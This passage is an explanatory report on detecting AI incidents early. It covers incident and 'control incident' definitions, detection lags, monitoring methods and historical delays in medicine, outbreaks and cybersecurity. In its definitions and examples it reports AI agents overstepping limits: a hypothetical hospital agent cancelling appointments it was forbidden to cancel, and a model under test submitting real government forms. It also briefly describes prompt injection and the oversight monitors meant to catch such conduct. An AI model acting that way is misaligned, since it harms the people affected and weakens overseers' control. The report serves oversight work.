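# Early-warning monitoring for AI failures and when incident detection should begin

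## What is an AI incident, and what does it mean to detect one early?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm or to a breach of limits that people have set for the system. Early-warning monitoring is the attempt to notice such events, or the conditions that produce them, while there is still time to act. Older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of close calls. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, listed late detection among the main findings of its Athens roundtable on serious AI incidents, along with unclear definitions and fragmented accountability. Unclear definitions make late detection hard to measure, because people must agree on what counts as an incident and when it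 began before they can say how late it was detected.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and failure modes

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that drafts common definitions for its members. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve the word "incident" for actual harm. An AI incident in their sense is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which at least one AI system, through the way people develop or use it or through a malfunction, causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

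- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI incident is broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property, and a system can cause an incident before release, for instance if its training infringes copyright. A serious incident involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death. Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so their wording allows for a series of events.

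An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. But a hazard can also be a condition that exists before anything has happened. For example, an AI system with unnecessary permission to delete medical records is a hazard. If it tries to delete them and a backup lock stops it, that is a near miss. If the records are deleted and a patient's treatment suffers, that is an incident.

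Engineers add a fourth term, failure mode, for a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. For example, deleting records whenever storage runs short is one failure mode, which might cause twenty incidents at ten hospitals. Someone can notice all twenty incidents without recognizing that they share the same failure mode.

Other bodies draw the line between an incident and a near miss differently. Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" events, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already occurred. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat where to draw the line as a design choice. They compare reporting systems on seven dimensions, one of which is how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it.

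### Control incidents, and why source and target differ

The US government's standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA) define incidents without reference to harm in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They call them "SI control incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

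A control incident occurs when one or more agents, AI systems that take actions on their own towards a goal, take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures, which may be explicit or implicit, define the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. The definition applies even if no one outside is harmed. For example, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode in which a model under test submitted real government forms instead of practice copies. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

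The agencies compare this with the older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to information or an information system and violations of security rules. In a cybersecurity incident, the system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. Many events are only one of the two. For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves a machine it should leave alone or writes to strangers may not have attacked any computer.

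The separation matters for detection because most security monitoring was built to spot intruders. An agent works with accounts and permissions that its operator gave it, so its misstep can look like an ordinary transaction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised the concern that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture unauthorised agent actions or changes in a model's behaviour. The remedy also differs. After an attack, the defender shuts the attacker out, whereas after a control incident the operator has to examine the agent and every similar agent still running.

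The word "uninstructed" has drawn criticism. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot for the affected firms. The co-founder has a product to sell, but the point is sound for detection. Whoever first notices the damage rarely knows whether an attacker was involved until the incident is investigated. Monitoring therefore has to catch both instructed and uninstructed actions and leave it to investigators to tell them apart, which the broad sense of "incident" allows.

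### The timeline and its lags

Six points mark the course of an incident. Onset is when the system starts to go wrong. The first available signal is the earliest trace that someone could have noticed, such as an odd entry in a log. Recognition is when someone understands that the trace points to a failure. Notification is when the people responsible tell those affected or the authorities. Publication is when the incident is made public. Containment is when the failure can do no further damage. The order after recognition varies, and some incidents are never made public.

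Three lags run between these points:

- **Detection lag** is the time from onset to recognition.
- **Notification lag** is the time from recognition to notification.
- **Disclosure lag** is the time from onset to publication, so it contains the detection lag.

Once someone recognises a threat, the speed of containment depends on response capacity, meaning the people, tools, authority and plans needed to contain it.

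A hypothetical case shows how the lags work. A hospital allows an AI agent to move outpatient appointments but never cancel them. After a software update, the agent starts cancelling eight follow-up visits a day.

| Date | Point | What happens | Days after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Onset | The agent cancels its first appointments | 0 |
| 5 March | First available signal | Cancellations in the booking log reach twice their usual level | 3 |
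| 13 April | Recognition | A manager compares patients' complaints with the log and sees the pattern | 42 |
| 15 April | Containment | The hospital withdraws the agent's access to bookings | 44 |
| 23 April | Notification | The hospital tells the patients and the health regulator | 52 |
| 1 July | Publication | The hospital publishes an account | 121 |

The detection lag is 42 days, the notification lag 10 and the disclosure lag 121. The first available signal came three days into the detection lag, before which the log held nothing unusual. For the remaining 39 days, the log contained evidence that no one read. The agent had cancelled about 352 appointments by the time it was contained. If someone had recognised the problem on 5 March and taken the same two days to stop it, the number would have been about 40.

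Real incidents seldom have such clear dates. Hoefer similarly separates the dates of an incident, its detection and its reporting, using the example of a false tip that a model sent to a police force in July. The model's developer detected it in late September and reported it to the police in early October. Even that incident had an identifiable start date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template includes fields for start, detection and end dates without formally defining them, so "end" might mean the repair of the system or the end of the harm. They propose that reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Harms that build up gradually across many people may have no clear start date.

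Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, which affects the measured detection lag. The hospital's lag is six weeks if it treats the whole run as one incident. If it counts every cancellation separately, the average falls to about three weeks, because the last cancellations before recognition have a lag of only a day or so, even though nobody noticed anything sooner. Average lag also leaves out incidents that no one ever detected, so an organisation can report a short average because it finds only the obvious failures.

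### Three meanings of "early"

People who call for early detection may want different things. One is detection before harm, which means finding hazards and near misses. At the hospital, this would have meant investigating why the agent tried to cancel an appointment in a trial run, even though the booking software blocked it. This kind of detection relies on leading indicators, which are measurements that change before harm occurs, such as capability test results or the number of near misses.

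The purpose of detecting an incident before harm spreads is to keep the number of patients who lose their appointments small, though some will already have lost theirs. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) builds its incident framework on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It asks organisations to strengthen detective controls, which limit the damage once an incident occurs, alongside preventive ones.

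Early detection can also mean detecting a failure before its failure mode has a name. Most automated monitors look for something a person has already described, so a filter for dangerous chemistry questions will never flag a cancelled appointment. Categories also become outdated; Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification by technical method from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They count the search for indicators of novel failure modes among the field's unsolved problems.

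Detecting an incident early in one sense does not ensure early detection in another. Ten hospitals might each stop the cancellations within a day and log them as a local fault. Harm would stay small at every hospital, but no one would learn that the agents share a failure mode. Alternatively, a researcher might identify the shared failure mode from the July publication, which would be far too late for the first hospital's patients but early for every hospital that has yet to install the agent.

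### Testing, monitoring and the two kinds of surveillance

Before release, developers test a model under controlled conditions for failures they anticipate. They can repeat a test and, if all goes well, stop it before anyone gets hurt. Monitoring after release gathers data from live operation, where, according to Sidhu and colleagues, attacks, unforeseen uses and emergent behaviour produce failures that no test anticipated. A failure found this way may already be affecting someone. Monitoring is also a less settled practice than testing. NIST (2026), reporting on three workshops and a literature review, recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

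The line between testing and deployment is less clear for agents, because an agent under test may act on the world outside the test. Sidhu and colleagues limit incident monitoring to the period after deployment. The definition by NIST, NSA and CISA covers development, evaluation and use, which implies that tests need their own monitoring.

Monitoring methods also differ in who acts first. Passive surveillance relies on reports that others send in, such as a patient's complaint, a user's bug report or a submission to a public database. It costs little and can reveal unexpected problems, since people can report what went wrong without having to categorize it. But someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the system and take the trouble to report it.

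Active surveillance means searching records or systems for signs of trouble. A weekly check of the hospital's cancellations would be a simple example. Sidhu and colleagues explain that AI providers do this in layers. Fast filters screen requests and answers as they pass, slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for patterns that the real-time filters may miss. A more sensitive search raises more false alarms, which are warnings of failures that aren't there. Staff have to check each one, and too many make them less attentive.

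Automated monitors and human reports cannot replace each other. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure does not apply directly to harms to the public, which differ from faults in a cloud service. If anything, automated monitors would probably do better with service faults, which occur on machines the provider already watches.

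Passive reports also lack a denominator, the total amount of use, so they can't show how often incidents occur. Eight complaints about an agent that handled fifty appointments suggest a much higher rate of problems than eight about one that handled fifty thousand. Similarly, a rise in reports may only reflect a rise in use.

### Who can see what

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
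| Developer of the model | Its own test results; requests and answers on its own service; the step-by-step record of agents it hosts | Effects inside other organisations; use of models that customers run on their own machines |
| Outside evaluator | Behaviour under test, as far as the developer grants access | Everyday use after release |
| Cloud provider | Computing load, network traffic, service faults | The purpose of a task and the limits on it |
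| Deploying firm | Audit logs of its own accounts, software and data; complaints from staff and customers | The agent's full record, if a vendor hosts it; the same failure at other firms |
| Affected third party | The damage, or an odd request | That an AI system was behind it |
| Government | Reports that reach it from many companies; its own intelligence | Events that nobody reports and that its own sources miss |
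| Public database | Press coverage and public submissions | Whatever has reached neither |

The public database has the narrowest coverage, though outsiders depend on it most. The OECD's monitor actively searches for incidents, using a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, but OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that it detects them from news outlets. The database has no entry for an incident that a company finds and keeps to itself. Trends in such data reflect press attention as well as the incidents themselves.

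Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all potential indicators of harm, as the hospital example shows. If the agent's developer hosts it, the developer has a record of every cancellation but may not know that the hospital forbade them. The hospital knows the rule and has the booking log, but lacks the agent's own record of what it did and why. The patients know that their appointments are gone but have no reason to suspect an AI system. To recognize the incident, someone must have at least two of these pieces of information.

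Few arrangements bring them together. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, explicitly provide for tracing a model's outputs downstream. Internal practice may go further than the published documents. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop asked for stronger contract terms on incident notification and on what each vendor must do.

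## How long have detection and response lagged behind new threats?

Medicine, public health and computer security have each measured, over many cases, how long people took to notice new dangers and act on them. Drug researchers count from the day a product goes on sale or from the first published report of harm, epidemiologists from the first patient's symptoms, and security companies from an attacker's first entry. Because these starting points differ, the figures are better for tracking one field over time than for comparing fields.

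### Medicines

Trials before approval rarely involve enough patients to reveal uncommon side effects, so some reactions appear only once a drug is in ordinary use. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 prescription medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn over a suspected adverse reaction, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They found the medicines by searching World Health Organization (WHO) lists, regulators' websites and reference books. For each medicine, they then searched the medical literature for the earliest report of the reaction that led to its withdrawal.

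| Interval | All products: median years (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median years (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

Each row has its own median, so the medians do not sum across rows. The time from launch to first report is roughly how long it took for a first signal to become available. The time from report to withdrawal covers everything after that, including how long it took for anyone to believe the report.

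First reports came sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports were not associated with faster withdrawals. For drugs launched after 1960, the interval between first report and withdrawal showed no consistent decline. Their evidence is mixed, because over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of all withdrawals studied. Some of the apparent progress is an effect of the method, because recent drugs with long delays were not in the data yet. A drug launched in 2000 could enter the list only if it was withdrawn within about 13 years, whereas a drug launched in 1955 had almost six decades.

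Weak evidence explains part of the delay. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which describe patients who fell ill after taking the drug but cannot establish that the drug caused the illness. Regulators also disagreed about what to do, with 179 products leaving the market in only one country and 43 leaving it worldwide. Some delays are reasonable, because a regulator can add a warning to the label instead, and withdrawing an effective medicine hurts the patients who depend on it.

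Withdrawals are rare, so a list of them is a poor guide to the typical drug. Downing and colleagues (2017), whose abstract appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, instead took the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and official safety communications. They found 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 drugs (32%). The median time from approval to the first event was a little over four years.

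For cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence, the first safety action came sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020 and reports a median of 2.2 years to the first safety action among the 36 that had any. But it counts ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so the shorter time does not show closer monitoring.

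### Disease outbreaks

Disease outbreaks move faster than drug reactions. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) examined 281 outbreaks that WHO had reported between 1996 and 2009. The median time from an outbreak's estimated start was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. Brewer later wrote for MDedge, a medical news outlet, that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

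The study expresses the trend as a hazard ratio of 1.073 per year, which means that an outbreak still undiscovered on, say, its tenth day was 7.3% more likely to be discovered that day than a similar outbreak a year earlier. The equivalent improvement for public communication was 6.2% a year. Chan and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in discovery in only one WHO region, the Western Pacific.

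In a follow-up, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) added 66 outbreaks from 2010 to 2014 and found medians of 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication over the whole period. The yearly improvement was now 5.5% for discovery and only 2.5% for communication. However, no outbreak after mid-2007 went undiscovered for more than 102 days, whereas an average of 2.5 a year had before then.

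Both studies estimate when each outbreak started, usually from the date of the first patient's symptoms or first visit to a doctor. Kluberg and colleagues think their approximations probably made the delays look somewhat too long. The yearly medians also depend on where outbreaks happen. Discovery took a median of 27 days in Africa and five in the Western Pacific, so a year with many African outbreaks looks slow even if no country has become slower.

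### The 7-1-7 target

In July 2021 a group of public health specialists proposed a common standard for these delays. Under this standard, described in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, health workers should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and have effective early response actions in place within seven days of notification. The early response consists of seven actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, and protecting staff and patients in health facilities.

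*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first five-country test of the target. Officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda reconstructed the dates of 41 events from 2018 to 2022 and identified what had delayed or sped up each step. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* describes a much larger assessment that Thailand has since run.

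| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events assessed | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met the whole target | 27% | 50% |

Thailand's figures show that a country can do fairly well at every step and still miss the target for half of events. If the three steps were independent, all three would succeed 52% of the time at the rates in the table, close to the actual 50%.

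The columns cannot be used to rank countries because the five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, while Thailand assessed everything that met its national criteria. In Bochner and colleagues' results, the median time to detection also varied by disease, from one day for diseases spread through food or water to 38 days for diseases spread by insects and similar carriers. Health workers' failure to suspect the disease was the most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of the 41 that officials named.

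The definitions also make delays look shorter. For a disease already present in a country, emergence begins only when cases rise above the usual level by a set amount, so a slow build-up below that threshold does not count as delay. Detection means the first record of the event "by any source or in any system". At the hospital whose AI agent cancelled appointments, an entry in the booking log might have met that definition weeks before the manager understood what it meant. The five countries' median of six days therefore does not prove that they were more than three times as fast as the worldwide figure from Kluberg and colleagues.

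### Computer intrusions

Security companies report "dwell time", the period from an attacker's entry into a network to detection. Of the measures used in these fields, it comes closest to the detection lag. The longest series comes from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and covers only the intrusions its staff investigated. The early figures below are Mandiant's own, and *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016) quotes the figure for 2015. Mandiant (2024) gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, and the two latest come from *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

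| Period | Median dwell time, days | Victims who found the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2011 | 416 | |
| 2015 | 146 | |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | 24 | |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The fall from more than a year to two weeks is the largest improvement in any of these fields, but it is not all due to better defense. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the gangs that use it have to reveal themselves to collect the money. Kutscher reports that in 2024 the median was five days when the attackers gave notice, ten when the victim found the intrusion and 26 when another outside party did. More ransomware therefore lowers the overall median even if victims have become no better at finding intrusions.

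In 2025 victims found more of the intrusions themselves, yet the median time to detection rose. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to more long-running intrusions, often through devices at the edge of a network that ordinary monitoring does not cover. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and also for cases of North Korean workers who obtained remote IT jobs under false identities.

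Other security companies' figures are based on different customers. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) reports that the median for Unit 42, the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks, fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to seven in 2024. For Sophos, it gives two days when the count includes customers whose networks Sophos already monitors, and seven days for customers who called it in to deal with an intrusion. Because the two-day figure includes organisations that had paid for monitoring, it is a poor guide to everyone else.

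### When the threat is known and the means are missing

Detection matters only if someone can act on it. Brewer wrote in MDedge that faster detection of outbreaks should help, but that there was not yet evidence to prove it improved outcomes. One likely reason is that response capacity varies even more than the speed of detection. *Exploring the burden of cholera in the WHO African region*, which covers outbreaks from 2000 to 2023, lists Congo, Cameroon and Ethiopia among the countries that mostly detected cholera on the day it appeared. After detection, control took a median of 100 days in Congo, 534 in Cameroon and 753 in Ethiopia, compared with six in Namibia.

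The United States had a similar experience with COVID-19 in early 2020. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January, which gave laboratories abroad enough information to design a test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed the first American case on 20 January, and by the time the health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, everyone in charge of American public health must have known of the threat.

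The country still had very little ability to find out who was infected. The FDA authorised CDC's test on 4 February, and CDC sent kits to state and local laboratories over the following days. Many laboratories could not get reliable results because one component of the kit reacted when it should not have. CDC acknowledged the fault on 12 February. Hospital and university laboratories could have filled part of the gap with their own tests, but the emergency rules required them to get the FDA's authorisation first. The FDA relaxed that requirement on 29 February, 40 days after the first confirmed case.

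Because tests were scarce, CDC's criteria largely limited testing to people with a relevant travel history or known contact with an infected person. On 26 February the agency announced that a patient in California had neither, a sign that the virus was already spreading undetected. At the end of the month, its public count of people tested was still below 500, excluding those evacuated from abroad. The FDA authorised the first high-volume commercial tests on 12 and 13 March, and the president declared a national emergency on the 13th.

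South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January and authorised its first commercial test on 4 February, the same days as the corresponding American steps. By the end of February it had tested tens of thousands of people. After a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), the Korean government had created a procedure for approving commercial tests quickly in an emergency. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of testing on deaths. It does show that two governments can recognise a threat on the same day and still differ greatly in their ability to respond.

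A shortage of capacity also delays detection. American officials knew that the virus had arrived, but without tests they could not tell where it was spreading, so each local outbreak was detected late even though everyone had recognised the national emergency.

Some shortages are cheap to fix. In the five-country test, the obstacle to response that officials named most often was a lack of money or other resources to get started. Responders began work within a day of notification in 80% of events but completed the early actions within seven days in only 49%. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations cut the median time to respond from six days to two. The fund let investigators travel without waiting for someone to approve the money.

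### From disaster to working institution

Other forms of capacity take years to build, and governments and industries have often started building them only after a disaster. Four well-known examples come from natural hazards, computer networks and nuclear power.

| Disaster | Institution | First working form | Time after the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific tsunami, 1 April 1946 | US tsunami warning centre in Hawaii | 1949 | About 3 years |
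| Indian Ocean tsunami, 26 December 2004 | Indian Ocean Tsunami Warning System | Initial network in mid-2006; regional centres took over in October 2011 | 1½ years; nearly 7 years |
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), Carnegie Mellon University | Before the end of 1988 | Under 2 months |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 28 March 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Founded December 1979; plant evaluations from 1980 | About 9 months to founding |

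The Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a sizeable share of the computers on the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency funded CERT/CC in response. CERT/CC could open quickly because its first job was to take reports from system administrators and put them in touch with experts, which required staff, a telephone line and an email address. US nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share lessons from faults through INPO. INPO had to recruit inspectors and agree on standards, but its members already ran the plants and held the records.

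A tsunami centre needs instruments on the seabed and along the coast, links to every country at risk, and a way to evacuate people from the beach. In the Indian Ocean, installing equipment and agreeing who would warn whom took up much of the seven years. In the meantime, from 2005, the Hawaiian centre and Japan's meteorological agency sent countries there interim advisories, using staff and methods acquired in the Pacific decades earlier.

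The intervals in the table start at the disaster, not at the decision to build a system, so they include the time people spent arguing over whether to build anything. Whether a system is "working" is also a matter of degree, as the two dates for the Indian Ocean show.

The response to SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from China to other countries in 2003, took a similar course. *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions* records that Congress funded a Global Disease Detection programme in 2004. Since before SARS, WHO's member states had been trying to revise the International Health Regulations, which oblige them to report dangerous outbreaks. They succeeded in 2005, two years after SARS spread, and the new rules took effect in 2007. According to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*, countries had until June 2012 to establish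 the core capacities the rules required, and a 2011 assessment found that several in the region still fell short.

### What changed when delays shrank

People became faster at detecting drug reactions, outbreaks and intrusions, but their responses sped up less. The delay between the first report of a drug reaction and the drug's withdrawal did not consistently shorten, and public announcements of outbreaks sped up at less than half the yearly rate that discovery did.

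For outbreaks, much of the early gain probably came from computers and the internet. ProMED (an email service in which experts vet disease reports), the Canadian network GPHIN and the website HealthMap made it possible to pick up local news of an illness before any government announced it. Kluberg and colleagues credit this technology with part of the initial fall in delays. They expect further progress to depend on local health systems, where improving access to doctors and building public trust cost more and take longer.

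It is unclear whether the revised health regulations also sped up discovery. Discovery was clearly faster after they took effect in June 2007 than before, but when Kluberg and colleagues tried other dividing years, the contrast was greatest in 2005. Countries may have been preparing for the rules, or SARS and the spread of the internet may have prompted the improvement anyway. The number of laboratories also grew in this period, with China's influenza network expanding from 63 to 441 between 2005 and 2009.

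How soon an outbreak is announced depends on officials' motives as well as on equipment. An official who knows of an outbreak must judge it serious, be willing to expose it and believe that publicity will help control it before announcing it. The first public reports of SARS came more than two months after doctors found the first cases, by which time over 300 people in China had caught the disease. Better sensors would have done little to shorten that delay. Other announcements were late because nobody had diagnosed the disease. Saudi Arabia's first MERS patient sought medical help about three months before the public learned of the disease, and doctors in Guinea did not at first identify Ebola in 2014.

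Drug regulators face a different difficulty. They receive more reports sooner, but additional case reports do not settle whether a drug caused an illness. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend starting formal studies earlier and considering temporary suspensions in the meantime, which would let regulators act before they know whether the drug is the cause.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

All of these samples leave out cases that would change the typical delay. A list of withdrawn drugs omits dangerous drugs that nobody has withdrawn and drugs whose risks were handled in good time by a label change. WHO's outbreak reports omit small outbreaks that died out or that a local clinic stopped. Mandiant's caseload includes only organisations that hired it, and no dwell-time figure can include an intruder whom nobody has found. Some of these omissions shorten the published delay and others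 lengthen it, so the true typical delay could be longer or shorter.

Famous individual cases are an even worse sample. Writers return to thalidomide (a sedative that caused birth defects), the painkiller Vioxx, the crash of TWA Flight 514, the ozone hole and the Boeing 737 MAX because people missed or discounted evidence in each of them. Few people write about a fault that an engineer fixed in its first week. The table of institutions has a similar bias, because it omits both disasters that led to no new institution and monitoring bodies set up in time to prevent a disaster.

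Hindsight also affects the date from which the delay is measured. Onakpoya and colleagues knew which reaction had led to each drug's withdrawal and searched backwards for its earliest mention. A doctor reading that report when it appeared would have seen one unproven suspicion among many, most of which were never confirmed. Judging whether six years was too slow would require knowing how many equally worrying reports turned out to be false alarms, which a study of withdrawn drugs cannot show.

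After the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers reviewed the whole sequence of warnings. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that more urgent testing of samples from California might have moved the global alert up by about a week, to 18 April. The virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States by then, so even the earliest plausible recognition would probably not have contained it. No single finding had looked exceptional at the time, because the cases came at the end of an ordinary flu season. Counting all the time between the first infection and the alert as avoidable delay would therefore overstate how much sooner the alert could have come.

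The longest lags are also among the hardest to measure accurately. Kutscher describes malicious software that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators may never learn how or when such an intrusion began.

The harm done by each day of delay varies between fields. If the number of infected people doubles every five days, one case becomes four after ten days and 16 after 20, so halving a 20-day delay prevents three quarters of the cases. The agent at the hospital cancelled a steady eight appointments a day, so halving the delay would have halved the damage. Harm from a drug grows with the number of people taking it, which can stay small for years and then rise quickly if the drug becomes popular.

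Much of the harm from a computer intrusion may occur as soon as the attacker reaches the data. Mandiant reports that its red teams, staff who attack clients' networks with permission, need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. The drop in median dwell time from 416 days to 24 gave intruders far less time to keep stealing, but it would not have stopped a theft that took a week. A further cut from ten days to four might stop such a theft.

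## Why were earlier dangers missed when evidence of them already existed?

Median delays measure how long people took to respond to a danger, but not which step delayed them. Someone has to record the first trace of a failure, pass it to people who can use it, accept that it is real, distinguish it from ordinary misfortune and then act on it. The warning failed at a different step in each of the five cases below. Investigators have reconstructed all five in enough detail to ask whether a monitor built beforehand would have helped, and what it would have needed to record.

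### Thalidomide: nobody was collecting reports

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in 1957. Its leaflets recommended the drug to pregnant women, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. Thalidomide damages the limbs, ears, eyes and internal organs of a developing embryo. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that the drug had affected about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide by the time West German sales ended in 1961.

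Thalidomide's sellers presented it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, but individual doctors had pieces of the evidence against it well before then. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* puts the first known case of malformed limbs after exposure to the drug in 1956, and reports of malformed newborns followed in 1959. At the end of 1960 Leslie Florence, a British doctor, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed tingling in their feet and hands, cold toes and cramps after taking thalidomide for between eight months and two years. The symptoms eased when they stopped taking it. The letter gave readers no reason to think of birth defects, but it did contradict the sellers' claim that the drug was completely safe.

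No one in West Germany was responsible for combining these observations. The country had no effective drug law or regulator, and scientists and practising doctors communicated poorly. Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries under various names, including Contergan in Germany and Distaval in Britain and Australia, so two doctors might not have realised that they suspected the same drug. Doctors also handed out free samples, and nobody will ever know precisely how many women took the drug. Without that number or the reports of harm, no one could calculate how often the drug caused injury.

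Two doctors ended the delay in late 1961. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, William McBride wrote to the *Lancet* from Australia that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at a meeting of German paediatricians, and a Sunday newspaper published it. Grünenthal stopped selling the drug in West Germany that November. The United States largely avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, doubted that it was safe and withheld approval.

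A register of births could have revealed thalidomide's harm sooner, but only if it had counted each type of malformation separately. McBride's figures imply ten malformed babies among 50 women who took the drug, where fewer than one would be normal, and a single attentive doctor could notice that. The effect is much harder to see across a whole region. If one mother in a hundred had taken thalidomide, the overall rate of malformations would have risen only from 1.5% to about 1.7%. A separate count of missing limbs would have been more useful, because they are so rare that even a few cases stand out. To find the cause, the register would also have needed to record what each mother took early in pregnancy. Even then, the first signal could hardly have come before 1958, because the earliest customers' babies had not yet been born.

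Governments mostly chose passive surveillance, a cheaper remedy. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected drug reactions, in 1964, and WHO has collected such reports internationally since 1968. Legislation took longer. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that Britain's Medicines Act of 1968 did not take effect until 1971 and applied only to new drugs, leaving thousands of older ones on sale without review.

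A reporting scheme in 1959 would have given doctors somewhere to send their suspicions, but they would still have had to suspect a drug. A register counts malformed babies whatever anyone thinks the cause is. Regulators also began to require stricter tests for birth defects before approving drugs, but *Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting of Congenital Malformations* points out that these tests can miss a drug that causes a rare malformation in only some exposed pregnancies.

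### TWA Flight 514: the warning stayed inside one airline

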